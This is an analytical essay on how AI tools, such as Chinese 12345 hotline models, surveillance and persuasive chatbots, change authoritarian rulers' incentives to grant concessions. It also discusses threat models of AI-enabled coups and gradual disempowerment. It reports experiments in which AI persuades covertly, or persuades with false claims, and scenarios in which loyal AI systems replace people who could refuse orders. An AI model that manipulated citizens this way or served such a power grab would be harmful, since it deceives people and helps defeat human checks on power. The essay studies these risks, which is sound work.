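A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read and summarise far more messages than a ministry's staff could. This should help a ruler get around false reports from officials, because the model could summarise the original complaints without each level of government making them sound better. Officials could still delete messages or record problems as solved, though, and the model's summaries would repeat those errors.

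Hidden opinions are harder to correct for. Suppose 60 percent of a city's residents dislike the government, but half of them write only favourable things about it. Even a model that classified every message correctly would estimate that 30 percent were dissatisfied. Reading ten times as many messages would not help, because everyone who hides their opinion makes the government look more popular than it is.

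More surveillance could make this worse. An opinion piece in The Diplomat (2021) argues that a government learns most when it watches people often but not constantly, because they speak freely when they wrongly think nobody is listening. It claims that China has gone past this point and that people there now censor themselves even in private conversations. An experiment in Kazakhstan tested part of this idea.

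In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) reminded a random group of survey respondents that the government can see what they do online. A second group read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read only the usual instructions. All three groups then answered sensitive questions about protest, sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine, and a harmless one about working long hours. The main finding, as stated in the title of Karpa's summary, is that "surveillance silences the informed." If the people who know most about politics are the first to censor themselves, a model that learns from public messages will miss some of the opinions a ruler most needs to hear.

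The experiment used survey answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about language models. A direct test could have a model estimate public opinion from people's messages and compare its estimates with an anonymous survey, before and after the government increased its surveillance. If the model's estimates became more favourable to the government while the anonymous answers stayed the same, the model would be reproducing opinions that people only pretended to hold.

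Individual opponents are also hard to find because there are so few of them. In a city of one million people with 1,000 radicals, a model that flags 90 percent of the radicals and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 900 radicals and 9,990 other people. Only about 8 percent of the people on the list would be radicals. If the radicals learned to write like their neighbours and the model caught only 30 percent of them, that share would fall to about 3 percent. Police who arrested everyone on the list would mostly be arresting people who had posed no threat, and would give their families a reason to oppose the government.

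A government could narrow the list with information that is harder to fake than an opinion, such as travel records, phone contacts and faces in a crowd. For example, a dissident who praises the president in every message may still have to show an identity card to board a train. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* (2026) describes how AI can make scattered records searchable in states with weak courts and politicised security services.

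People have much less reason to hide a complaint about a broken drain than a wish for new rulers, so a government that used language models to read complaints would learn more about drains than about opponents. That information should make small concessions more likely. The tools in the Chinese studies, such as identity checks and facial recognition, are better at finding particular people. A government that had both kinds of tool could repair the drain and also stop the person who organised the neighbours to complain about it.

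## What does AI change about the cost of answering demands?

Answering a demand takes four steps: hearing it, working out which office should handle it, replying to the person who made it, and remedying its cause. AI is making the first three much cheaper. The fourth usually still takes money or labour, or imposes a loss on someone who may be powerful enough to resist. A city that uses software instead of a clerk to take reports of broken drains, for example, still has to pay a plumber to fix them. Marx expected Bonaparte to fail at the fourth step because whatever he gave to some people, he had to take from others.

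### One worker's unpaid wages

A building worker in Beijing whose contractor owes him 18,000 yuan, or three months' pay, might open the city's app and speak to Jingjing, an AI agent that takes requests for the 12345 hotline. Beijing Daily's *One Hotline Gives City Governance New Speed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which staff complained about uncollected rubbish. The software transcribed their speech and prompted them to give the address and say how long the rubbish had been there and whether they had contacted the building's managers. It then mapped the location for them to confirm. For unpaid wages, it would presumably prompt the worker for the employer, the site and the sum.

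Sorting requests is hard. Guangdong province's official list has 4,691 kinds of request, according to Xiao Longping's *Wei Wentao: Using AI to Move Hotlines from Experience to Intelligence* (2026). A wage complaint might belong to the labour inspectors, the construction department or the police, and each may hope that another will take it. Legal Daily's *Inside Beijing's 12345 Hotline Hall* (2026) describes a call about construction noise. While the operator calmed the caller, an AI assistant looked up the relevant guidance and the questions to ask. It then wrote a summary and recommended an office, and when the call ended the system sent a work order to the local subdistrict.

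Software can also write the reply, telling the worker what the law says and which documents he needs, but he still has not been paid. The contractor might have to pay him out of profits, or might have no money because a developer has not paid the contractor. An official would then have to confront the developer. If the building is a new school, the debtor could be the district government that employs the official. The state could pay the worker itself, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

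Other complaints are easier to resolve because the remedy is a decision or a document. CCTV's *12345: Change After the Call Goes Through* (2026) mentions a mother in the city of Zhongshan who urgently needed a residence permit so that her child could change schools. She requested it through the hotline and got it in one day instead of the usual eight working days. AI could plausibly make all four steps cheap in a case like hers.

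*Guangdong Launches Deeper Reform of Its 12345 Hotlines* (Pan Liang, 2026) describes a case in Zhuhai that is more typical of the work left after software has routed a complaint. Residents of one building kept noticing a sharp smell at night, and neither the property managers nor the gas company could find the source. An AI system sent the complaint to the right neighbourhood office, and volunteers then kept watch floor by floor at night until they traced the smell to an old gas water heater. The whole process took two months. CCTV reports that, in surveys from several places, disputes with neighbours and property managers make up more than 60 percent of hotline requests, and many of those also need someone to visit in person.

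### What hotline officials claim

Chinese local governments began adding large language models to their 12345 hotlines in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that they could run on their own computers. A think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had deployed the model for some purpose by early March, according to China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*.

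Officials soon reported large improvements. China Daily's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (2025) published Guangzhou's figures in February, and iLiaoning's *Liaoning's 12345 Hotline System Integrates DeepSeek* (2025) published Liaoning province's in September. Yu Xiaoming's *Jiayuguan's 12345 Hotline Improves Its Intelligent Services* (2026) reported on the north-western city of Jiayuguan in November.

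| Place | What officials or suppliers reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | Waits 43% shorter; 97% accuracy in directing calls | China Daily |
| Liaoning | Efficiency up "nearly 20 times"; over 95% accuracy | iLiaoning |
| Shenzhen | Over 95% accuracy in directing requests; 89% fewer repeat requests after merging | Pan Liang |
| Jiayuguan | Average handling time per work order down from 8 minutes to 3; 78% of requests answered directly | Yu Xiaoming |

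All these numbers come from the governments that bought the systems or, in Shenzhen's case, from a report that relies heavily on China Telecom, which supplies the systems. Guangzhou announced its figures weeks after DeepSeek released the model and also credited "other new technologies", so DeepSeek may have contributed little to them. Liaoning did not define efficiency. The province's hotline technology chief said that dispatching a request used to take ten minutes and now takes a few seconds, according to *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, by the pseudonymous writer Soon Kueh. That would make dispatch much faster, but the office that receives the request might still take a week to deal with it.

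A city can also speed up replies without AI. In July 2025 the Nanjing police sent ten staff to the city's hotline centre. A police official told CCTV that requests for help that once had a five-day limit now usually take about ten minutes, and that the ten staff settle 40 percent of requests on the spot. If a hotline installed a model and brought in officials in the same year, its managers couldn't tell from its averages which had helped more.

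Coverage was also patchy at first. A Sun Yat-sen University survey of 36 major cities, summarised by Soon Kueh, found AI services on only 14 of their hotline websites. Five of those could file a request for the user, and three could transfer a call. The rest mostly answered questions. Adoption has since spread, at least in rich provinces. By July 2026, hotlines in 20 Guangdong cities were using AI tools to help operators, sort requests or merge duplicates, according to Pan Liang.

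Beijing has kept its 12345 hotline workforce at about the same size, and AI seems so far to have helped those workers handle more requests. Soon Kueh reports that the hotline had 750 seats, 1,700 staff and 40,000 to 50,000 calls a day in 2023. Beijing News's *Beijing's 12345 Has Taken About 200 Million Requests* (2026) reports the same number of seats and just over 1,700 operators in October 2026, but more than 70,000 requests a day. Some of those requests arrived through the app, so the two daily totals aren't quite comparable.

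### Cheaper complaints, and more of them

People complain more when complaining is easy and seems to work. Jiangsu's hotline handled 11.1 million requests in 2017 and 44.4 million in 2025, in a province of 85 million people, according to CCTV. Most of that growth came before language models, so AI did not start it. But after Jiayuguan introduced a new phone app that lets residents photograph a problem and report it with one tap, requests through that channel rose 50 percent.

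This matters for the budget. As an invented example, suppose a city receives a million complaints a year and spends 30 yuan on hearing, sorting and answering each one. Half of them need a remedy, which costs 400 yuan on average. AI then cuts the cost of processing a complaint to 5 yuan.

| | Before AI | With AI, same number of complaints | With AI, 50% more complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing | 30 million | 5 million | 7.5 million |
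| Remedies | 200 million | 200 million | 300 million |
| Total (yuan) | 230 million | 205 million | 307.5 million |

AI cuts the cost of processing by five-sixths but the total cost by only 11 percent. If easier complaining raises the number of complaints by half, the city must spend a third more than before AI to remedy them all. If it keeps its old budget of 230 million, it can pay for about 556,000 remedies, up from 500,000. But 750,000 people now need one, so about 194,000 go without, whereas nobody did before.

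In the earlier example, halving the cost of universal benefits was enough to make the ruler switch from repression to concessions. AI could halve the cost of services such as permits and advice, where most of the cost is administration. It could not do the same for cash payments or new drains unless it also reduced the cost of raising the money or doing the building work.

Making it easier to complain also helps a ruler who does not want to fix much. Suppose an app lets the resident in the earlier example write to the government more quickly, so that the time she spends is worth 10 yuan instead of 50. She will then complain if she thinks her chance of success is above 2 percent, instead of 10 percent. The government can therefore ignore many more complaints before people stop telling it what is wrong.

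Replies may also lose some of their value. When an official had to write each one, a careful answer was a sign that somebody had taken the matter seriously. It is very weak evidence of that once everyone gets a careful answer within seconds, and people may start to judge the hotline only by whether the problem goes away.

### Finding people who have not asked

In October 2025 China's internet regulator and its main economic planning agency told government departments how to use large AI models. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) list thirteen possible uses, including inspecting bridges, helping law enforcement, and sorting calls and work orders. The models are supposed to support officials rather than replace them, and departments must label what the models produce.

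One of the uses is to "find people for policies". A department would compare its records on residents with the rules for a benefit, then contact those who qualify or fill in part of the form for them. This might help with Dibao, the subsistence payment that most entitled households did not receive in the 2012 study. Software that found all of them would make the fourth cost visible. If a quarter of entitled families now receive the payment, paying the rest at the same rate would quadruple the bill. A local government that couldn't afford this would have to pay each family less, tighten the rules or limit its search for entitled families.

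Automatic matching could also reduce officials' discretion, which Pan found them using to favour people they thought might cause trouble. And a family that receives money without asking does not learn, as the veterans in Jiangxi did, that petitioning together works. Gramsci saw the same advantage for rulers in reform from above.

Another recommended use is to analyse public feedback to see whether a policy is working. Beijing already does something similar with its hotline records. Each month the city picks a common problem and tries to fix its cause, and Beijing Daily reports that this has covered more than 70 problems and produced over 500 policies. The Nanjing police told CCTV that the requests they receive, which peaked at 137,000 in 2024, began to fall clearly at the end of 2025 as they worked on common causes. The police were describing their own work, but fixing a cause once is plausibly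 cheaper than answering the same complaint every week. Beijing still chooses which causes to work on, so this is selective responsiveness on a larger scale.

Combining complaints also shows a government which people share a grievance. If forty workers from one building site each phoned the hotline about their wages, software that merges repeat requests would show a single dispute with one contractor, and an official could make the contractor pay all forty at once. The official would also know that forty angry people have the same employer, possibly before they have found one another. The software is equally useful whether he then calls the contractor or the police, and that choice depends on what his superiors want.

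### Can superiors see what local officials bury?

The guidelines allow provinces to run models and computing power for the governments below them, and counties should "in principle" use those instead of building their own. The guidelines also encourage departments to share data, though they don't mention complaint records specifically. If a county's complaints passed through a provincial system, provincial staff might be able to read them before a county official could soften or delete them.

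Guangdong comes close to this. Xiao reports that the province's system has put standard labels on more than 100 million work orders, including labels for the bodies responsible. More than 30,000 offices handle requests, far too many for provincial staff to follow by reading files. With labelled records, staff could look for an office that keeps passing wage complaints to others, or one whose callers phone again a week after it closes their cases. New provincial rules also require offices to redo work orders when the caller is dissatisfied. Xiao quotes a provincial spokesman who says the reform is partly meant to stop officials from passing the buck and from closing cases they have not really dealt with.

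The process is weakest at the end. A superior may see the original complaint, but the report that it has been solved usually comes from the local official who handled it. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that some officials put great effort into "settling" the work order instead of the problem, and that a few treat the person who complained as the problem to solve. In May 2025 the central government told local governments not to set unrealistic targets or chase rankings. A Jiangsu official told CCTV that much of the province no longer counts satisfaction scores in officials' appraisals.

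Beijing says its resolution and satisfaction rates have both stayed above 97 percent. A target can stop being useful when nearly every office scores close to the maximum, because no one can use the scores to tell a good office from one that is good at closing files. A very high score could also still leave many people unhappy. If the rates cover all 25.8 million requests Beijing received in 2025, three percent would be about 770,000 requests.

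Some checks are hard to cheat. In Zhuhai, drones photograph a reported problem and then photograph it again after the department says it has finished. This works for 76 kinds of complaint, such as illegal building. Drone photographs can't show whether a contractor has paid his workers. Officials could ask them through automated calls, and both Beijing and Jiayuguan use or are trying out AI for follow-up calls. But a worker who fears losing his job may say he has been paid, so bank records would be better evidence.

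Officials can also move a case out of the count. Jiangsu's hotline rules, in force since June 2026, exclude disputes that are already in court, in arbitration or in the separate petition system. This is defensible because hotline staff are not judges. But an official who persuaded the worker to file for arbitration would have one fewer unsolved wage complaint in his figures, even if the worker was still waiting for his 18,000 yuan.

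Shared models therefore make it harder to hide that people complained, but they are less useful for establishing what happened afterwards. They may even make this harder to establish, because drafting documents is another of the thirteen recommended uses, and an office can now produce a convincing report of work it has not done. The two agencies seem to have expected some of this, since they warn against "digital formalism", meaning technology that officials adopt for show. Giving higher-level officials access also does not help with complaints that those officials would prefer to suppress.

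### Persuasion instead of a remedy

A ruler who does not want to pay for a remedy could try to convince people that they don't need one. He might argue that the delay is somebody else's fault, or that the country cannot afford it. Governments have always made such arguments, but before AI they could not make them in a separate conversation with each citizen.

AI is very good at such conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations in the first study typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders competed for cash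 prizes, and some were among the world's best debaters.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. A government with a poor case would therefore be at little disadvantage, as long as people kept reading.

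In the fourth experiment, the AI asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers who had raised money for similar causes raised them by 7 pence.

The effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A ruler who relied on persuasion would have to keep repeating it, which would be unnecessary with workers who had received their wages. But a brief effect could be enough if the ruler only needed people to stay at home during one dangerous week.

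Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied chatbots that try to persuade people without telling them, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

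The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, so it may have had few chances. A state that quietly altered a popular chatbot would face the same limit. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli 2026) makes the same point with an example from the American midterm elections. Only 1.7 percent of the voters whom one campaign's chatbots contacted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 contacted.

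Open persuasion can also annoy people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that the Americans and Britons surveyed found political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade them.

A government has one advantage over a campaign because people who phone its hotline chose to call and want something, so they are likely to listen for a few minutes. China's guidelines list thirteen uses, none of which is changing people's opinions, but departments do have to decide which questions their models should refuse. A hotline model's replies could easily defend the government instead of explaining how to make a claim.

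Persuasion might not work on these callers. Participants in the experiments were judging public policies, and few could have checked the arguments against their own lives, but the building worker knows whether he has been paid. Persuasion seems more likely to succeed on questions he can't answer from his own experience, such as whether the city or the contractor is to blame, or whether other cities are worse. Shifting the blame could still help a ruler, because he could leave the wages unpaid and lose less support.

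AI can also change people's opinions without changing their actions, or the reverse. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other, but the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A ruler might therefore improve his ratings without making committed opponents less willing to act. Organisers could use the same technology to get sympathisers to sign or turn up, if the government let them have it.

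None of these experiments tested persuasion by a ruling government, let alone one that censors its critics. Censorship might make persuasion more effective because people would hear fewer replies to it, but distrust might make it less effective because many people discount what officials tell them. A lottery among real complainants, like the one proposed earlier, could test this by giving some of them a persuasive explanation instead of a remedy and counting how many complained again or joined others in complaining. Asking them whether the explanation had convinced them would be much less reliable, because people who fear the government have good reason to tell its chatbot that they now agree.

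## What happens to concessions if the state needs fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers?

A ruler who can easily grant public demands still needs a reason to do so. Bonaparte had one because he depended on other people. Peasants voted for him and paid taxes, soldiers enforced his orders, and officials ran the country from day to day. If machines had done most of this work, he could have ignored many of these people without losing anything he needed. Some writers expect AI to put governments in this position, and they often compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue. But oil states have differed greatly from one another in how they treat their people, and those differences suggest when a ruler who does not need people's work will still share with them.

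### What Bonaparte needed from other people

Marx wrote that taxes were the "life source" of the army, the bureaucracy, the priests and the court. The soldiers were a continuing expense because those who obeyed during the December coup could still disobey later.

| Group | What Bonaparte needed | How its members could refuse | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peasants | Votes, taxes and recruits | Vote against him, or resist taxes and conscription | Little at first; a weaker army law in 1868 |
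| Soldiers | Willingness to use force | Stand aside, as many did when the king fell in 1848 | Food, drink and cash |
| Officials | Tax collection, policing and help at elections | Delay or ignore orders | Their old salaries and new posts |
| Urban workers | Labour | Strike | Public works, and a limited right to strike from 1864 |

A ruler's need for people gives them leverage only if they can act together, and quickly enough to hurt him. A peasant family that refused to pay its taxes would have its furniture seized, and the government would hardly notice the missing money, but a regiment that refused to march could quickly end a reign. French peasants therefore had little of this leverage to lose, while soldiers and officials had a great deal.

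### How a state could stop needing its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes the influence people exert on a state deliberately, by voting or protesting, from the influence they have without trying, because the state needs their labour, taxes and military service. A government that wants productive taxpayers has a reason to build schools even if nobody asks for them. The paper argues that people underestimate this second kind of influence because they have never seen a state that could do without their contributions.

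AI could make the government less dependent on its citizens. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the government would get most of its revenue by taxing the profits from them, and educating citizens would no longer increase that revenue much. If machines did most police and military work, the government would have less reason to worry about angering soldiers or the communities they come from. Software could also replace officials and judges, who now use their own judgement when they apply the law and sometimes refuse to apply it.

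Marx described a small step in this direction. Frenchmen with money could pay substitutes to do their military service, and he thought these substitutes had come to make up much of the army, which hunted rebellious peasants through the countryside. An army with weaker ties to the villages was more useful against the peasants, though Bonaparte still had to pay the substitutes.

This could happen without anyone planning it. A government might automate its army because a rival is doing so, or its offices because software is cheaper. Rulers might also like automated officials because they never build a following of their own. At first, crime and petty corruption could fall and services could improve. Elections might continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that it would become less responsive over time.

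The historical part of this argument has reasonable support. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on how democracies arose, von Knebel (2026) reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed recruits and higher taxes. Employers' growing need for educated workers may also have helped extend the vote. He finds less support for the idea that rulers gave people the vote because they feared armed citizens, since countries where more people own guns are not reliably more democratic.

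Imperial Germany is a difficult case for the argument. Before 1914 it needed conscripts, taxpayers and skilled workers as much as any state in Europe. Its workers got sick pay and pensions, and most men could vote, but the chancellor still answered to the emperor. A ruler who needs people has a reason to give them something, but he may be able to choose a concession that leaves him in charge. Institutions may also outlast the needs that created them, so a democracy that stopped needing conscripts would not automatically take back the vote.

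### Oil states that share and oil states that do not

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put every government in that position. In their view, powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people produce taxes or profits and because they can affect who holds power. AI that did nearly all work would remove the first reason. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would earn nothing from paying those teachers.

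One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Intelligence Curse puts oil's share at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached such levels elsewhere, those governments would be starting to resemble rentier states.

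Norway shares its oil wealth, mostly through a national fund worth over $300,000 per person, while most people in the mineral-rich Democratic Republic of the Congo are extremely poor. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that Norway succeeded largely because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. One reader fairly objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. Political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic at all.

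A closer comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, in Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023). Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each of them for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, because the president's small entourage kept most of the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, lists Oman among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Eibl and Hertog's evidence contradicts this.

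Oman's government did not share its oil money at first. Sultan Said, who ruled when the oil was discovered in the 1960s, spent 75 percent of his 1968 budget on defence, 1.3 percent on health and 0.8 percent on education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people." Meanwhile, a revolt in the southern region of Dhofar had grown into a Marxist movement that wanted to take over the whole country, and a second group began organising in the north. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British backing.

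Qaboos and the British both thought development was necessary to prevent a revolution. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also increased military spending, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels. Growing oil income let him pay for both, so he avoided the problem Marx saw in France, where the ruler could give to some people only by taking from others.

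Eibl and Hertog conclude that oil revenue allows rulers to be generous and that an organised threat to the regime motivates them to be. They tested this worldwide by comparing countries where such a threat arose with artificial control groups built from countries where none did. In oil states where a movement sought to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil states that faced no such threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil. The results for primary schools were mixed. Threats do not arise at random, and the strong British influence makes Oman unusual, but the Omani case clearly shows that Said kept money he could have shared.

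If this is right, the most important question about AI is whether organised threats will survive it. Drago and Laine doubt that they will. They expect governments with advanced AI to spot nearly all threats early, and they think autonomous drones could make armed revolt hopeless, which would raise the cost of revolt, the decisive factor in formal models. They also argue that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can return to repression later.

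Oman is some evidence against the last point, since child deaths there kept falling for more than thirty years after the rebels lost. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to organise around. That protection would be weaker if AI made organising much harder. Qaboos also still needed Omanis to staff his army and offices, so we cannot tell from Oman what a ruler would do if he needed nobody.

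### Replacing the people who could refuse

Bonaparte needed generals, soldiers and policemen to carry out his coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on such cooperation. This gives the many people who have to take part a chance to refuse. The report argues that AI systems much more capable than those of 2025 could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to one person or a small group, which would make it easier to seize power, even in an established democracy.

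After his coup, Bonaparte had to keep rewarding the men who had helped him because he still needed them. A ruler with these loyal machines could eventually replace his supporters, so they would have good reason to doubt his promises.

Officers who can see that they will soon be unnecessary might refuse to help the ruling group. They have the most reason to resist while they still command troops. The danger that they won't resist is greater if automation happens gradually and for ordinary reasons, such as saving lives in war, because there may be no single moment when resisting seems urgent.

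The online essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* accepts that autonomous forces would still depend on people for supply chains, maintenance and organisation, but argues that far fewer people would be able to stop a government by refusing to cooperate.

If a state needs fewer people, those it still needs do not necessarily have less leverage. At fifteen francs a man, half a million soldiers would have cost Bonaparte 7.5 million francs. If he had needed only 5,000 technicians, the same money would have given each of them 1,500 francs. He could have kept most of that money if the technicians were easy to replace. But if they could have shut down the army by acting together, they might have demanded more than the soldiers ever got.

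Evidence that governments are replacing people with AI is limited so far. Chinese police departments hired fewer people after they bought facial recognition, but Beijing's complaint hotline has kept about the same number of operators while adding AI. Neither case involves the people who would have to carry out a coup.

### Would voters and institutions keep their power?

One reply is that citizens can vote for a share of the wealth even if nobody needs their work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that the returns from automation have to go somewhere and that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Most pensioners, for example, no longer work, but politicians in many democracies are careful not to cut pensions because pensioners vote.

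This reply is strong where elections decide who governs, but much weaker where they do not. Bonaparte restored the vote but left the elected legislature with little power. Pensioners also have allies in their working relatives, who expect to grow old themselves. A whole population without jobs would have nearly all the votes, but it would have no such allies.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxation and representation is as important as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests. He recalls the American politician Mitt Romney's remarks about the "47 percent", who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. The case of the French peasants also supports his doubt, since they paid heavy taxes and got little in return. But Mowshowitz does not find this reassuring, because he thinks people's leverage comes from what they could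 do if the government mistreated them, including striking, rebelling and not being there to work. AI could weaken all of these even if the tax system stayed the same.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their reason to serve most citizens, but argues that some people would keep power. If wages disappeared, income would go to the people who owned the machines, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The essay predicts that, unless AI pursues goals of its own, power would gather among owners of capital, company executives and government officials. It also predicts that the change would be slow enough for people to understand it and respond.

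Whether people respond depends partly on how they interpret events. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that slides towards disaster without much opposition. He thinks people may organise against AI because they expect it to harm them, well before it has made them powerless. This is plausible, and that would be the best time to organise, because a strike hurts employers most while they still need the strikers. But organising early does not guarantee success. The Paris workers who rose in June 1848 lost despite having weapons and experience.

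A government that ran on AI would depend on the companies that build the models, make the chips and supply the electricity, which would give those companies leverage. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Having several suppliers could limit a ruler because one might refuse an illegal order that another accepted. But the suppliers would have less reason to bargain for anyone else. Bonaparte's officials used their position to recover their own salaries, and new AI elites of the kind Kaire describes in China might likewise ask for contracts and tax breaks.

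Cheap weapons could also spread beyond governments. Von Knebel notes a prediction that fully autonomous drones will become widely available to non-state groups within about twenty years. Wider access might give rulers a reason to keep the public content, but it would also arm terrorists and criminals.

### Could abundance make concessions nearly free?

Marx thought Bonaparte had to take from one group to give to another. If AI made a country vastly richer, its ruler might not have to. Suppose a decent standard of living for everyone costs 20 percent of a country's output. If output grew tenfold and prices stayed the same, it would cost only 2 percent. A ruling group might pay that out of mild sympathy, or to avoid even a small risk of unrest.

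But prices might change. AI could make medical advice or entertainment almost free, while data centres could raise the price of land and energy by competing with households for them. If the cost of the same standard of living tripled, providing it would take 6 percent of the larger output. People might also expect a higher standard of living as the country grew richer.

Existing tax systems could be another problem. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled this for the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. An example with invented figures shows how growth can worsen a budget. An economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 40 percent and capital income at 20 percent, and spends the resulting 32 on public services. Automation then raises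 output to 112 but lowers the workers' share to 56 percent. Wages rise to 62.7 and tax revenue to 34.9, but if spending on services grows as fast as the economy, it reaches 35.8 and the government runs a deficit.

In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario, automation makes the EU economy 12 percent larger, but the deficit grows by almost 1 percent of output if public services expand by the 11.3 percent that people would want. If governments hold services at their old level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 percent of output. They could expand services by 7.3 percent without increasing the deficit.

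The model suggests that growth alone may not pay for generous benefits. It assumes moderate automation and unchanged tax rates, so it does not rule out that a much richer society could afford them. A government could raise taxes on capital, but Marx's problem would return because it would be taking from owners to give to everyone else. The owners might be rich enough not to mind much, but they would also be among the few people the government still needed.

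The cost of a benefit also depends on whether it grows with the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that some kind of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, may become necessary if AI automates nearly all work. It recommends considering a link between the payment and total output, so that people do not fall behind as the economy grows. In the example above, such a link would be much better for citizens, but it would keep the cost to the state at 20 percent of output instead of letting it fall to 2 percent.

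Small concessions could backfire. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that giving away a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while giving away a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict more effectively than payments to local governments. A ruler who gave away 2 percent because it cost him little might therefore be making a mistake.

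Generous payments would also make citizens more dependent on the state, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the state gains leverage over people who live mainly on its money. They usually can't get payments from a different government, whereas a worker whom the government dislikes may find another employer. This would make it easier to punish people for organising. *Position* argues for passing AI taxes early, while governments still have a reason to listen to citizens. An early law would help only if later governments could not easily repeal it.

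### Three possible outcomes

If AI greatly reduces a ruler's need for other people, concessions could continue because the ruler gives up little by granting them, shrink because they are unnecessary, or survive only for the people who control AI.

| Outcome | What would make it likely | Closest historical case | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions continue | The ruler has plenty of money and still sees some danger in refusing | Oman after 1970 | Benefits rise with output even in quiet years |
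| Concessions shrink | Most people can neither help nor harm the ruler | Oman before 1970 | Revenue rises while schools and clinics decline |
| Concessions go only to those who control AI | A few suppliers or technicians can still stop the government from working | Equatorial Guinea, where insiders took most of the oil money | Contracts and legal privileges go to a small group |

Von Knebel thinks the first outcome could be very stable. An autocracy that gave its citizens basic services, as the Gulf states do, might have popular support without depending on their work. This would be the most comfortable version of selective responsiveness, and people might see little reason to give it up.

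Rulers are unlikely to grant a concession just because it is inexpensive. Sultan Said of Oman could easily have afforded a few more schools, but he feared what educated people might do. A ruler of an AI-assisted state might likewise provide medicine and entertainment freely while refusing inexpensive things that help people organise, such as independent newspapers or legal trade unions.

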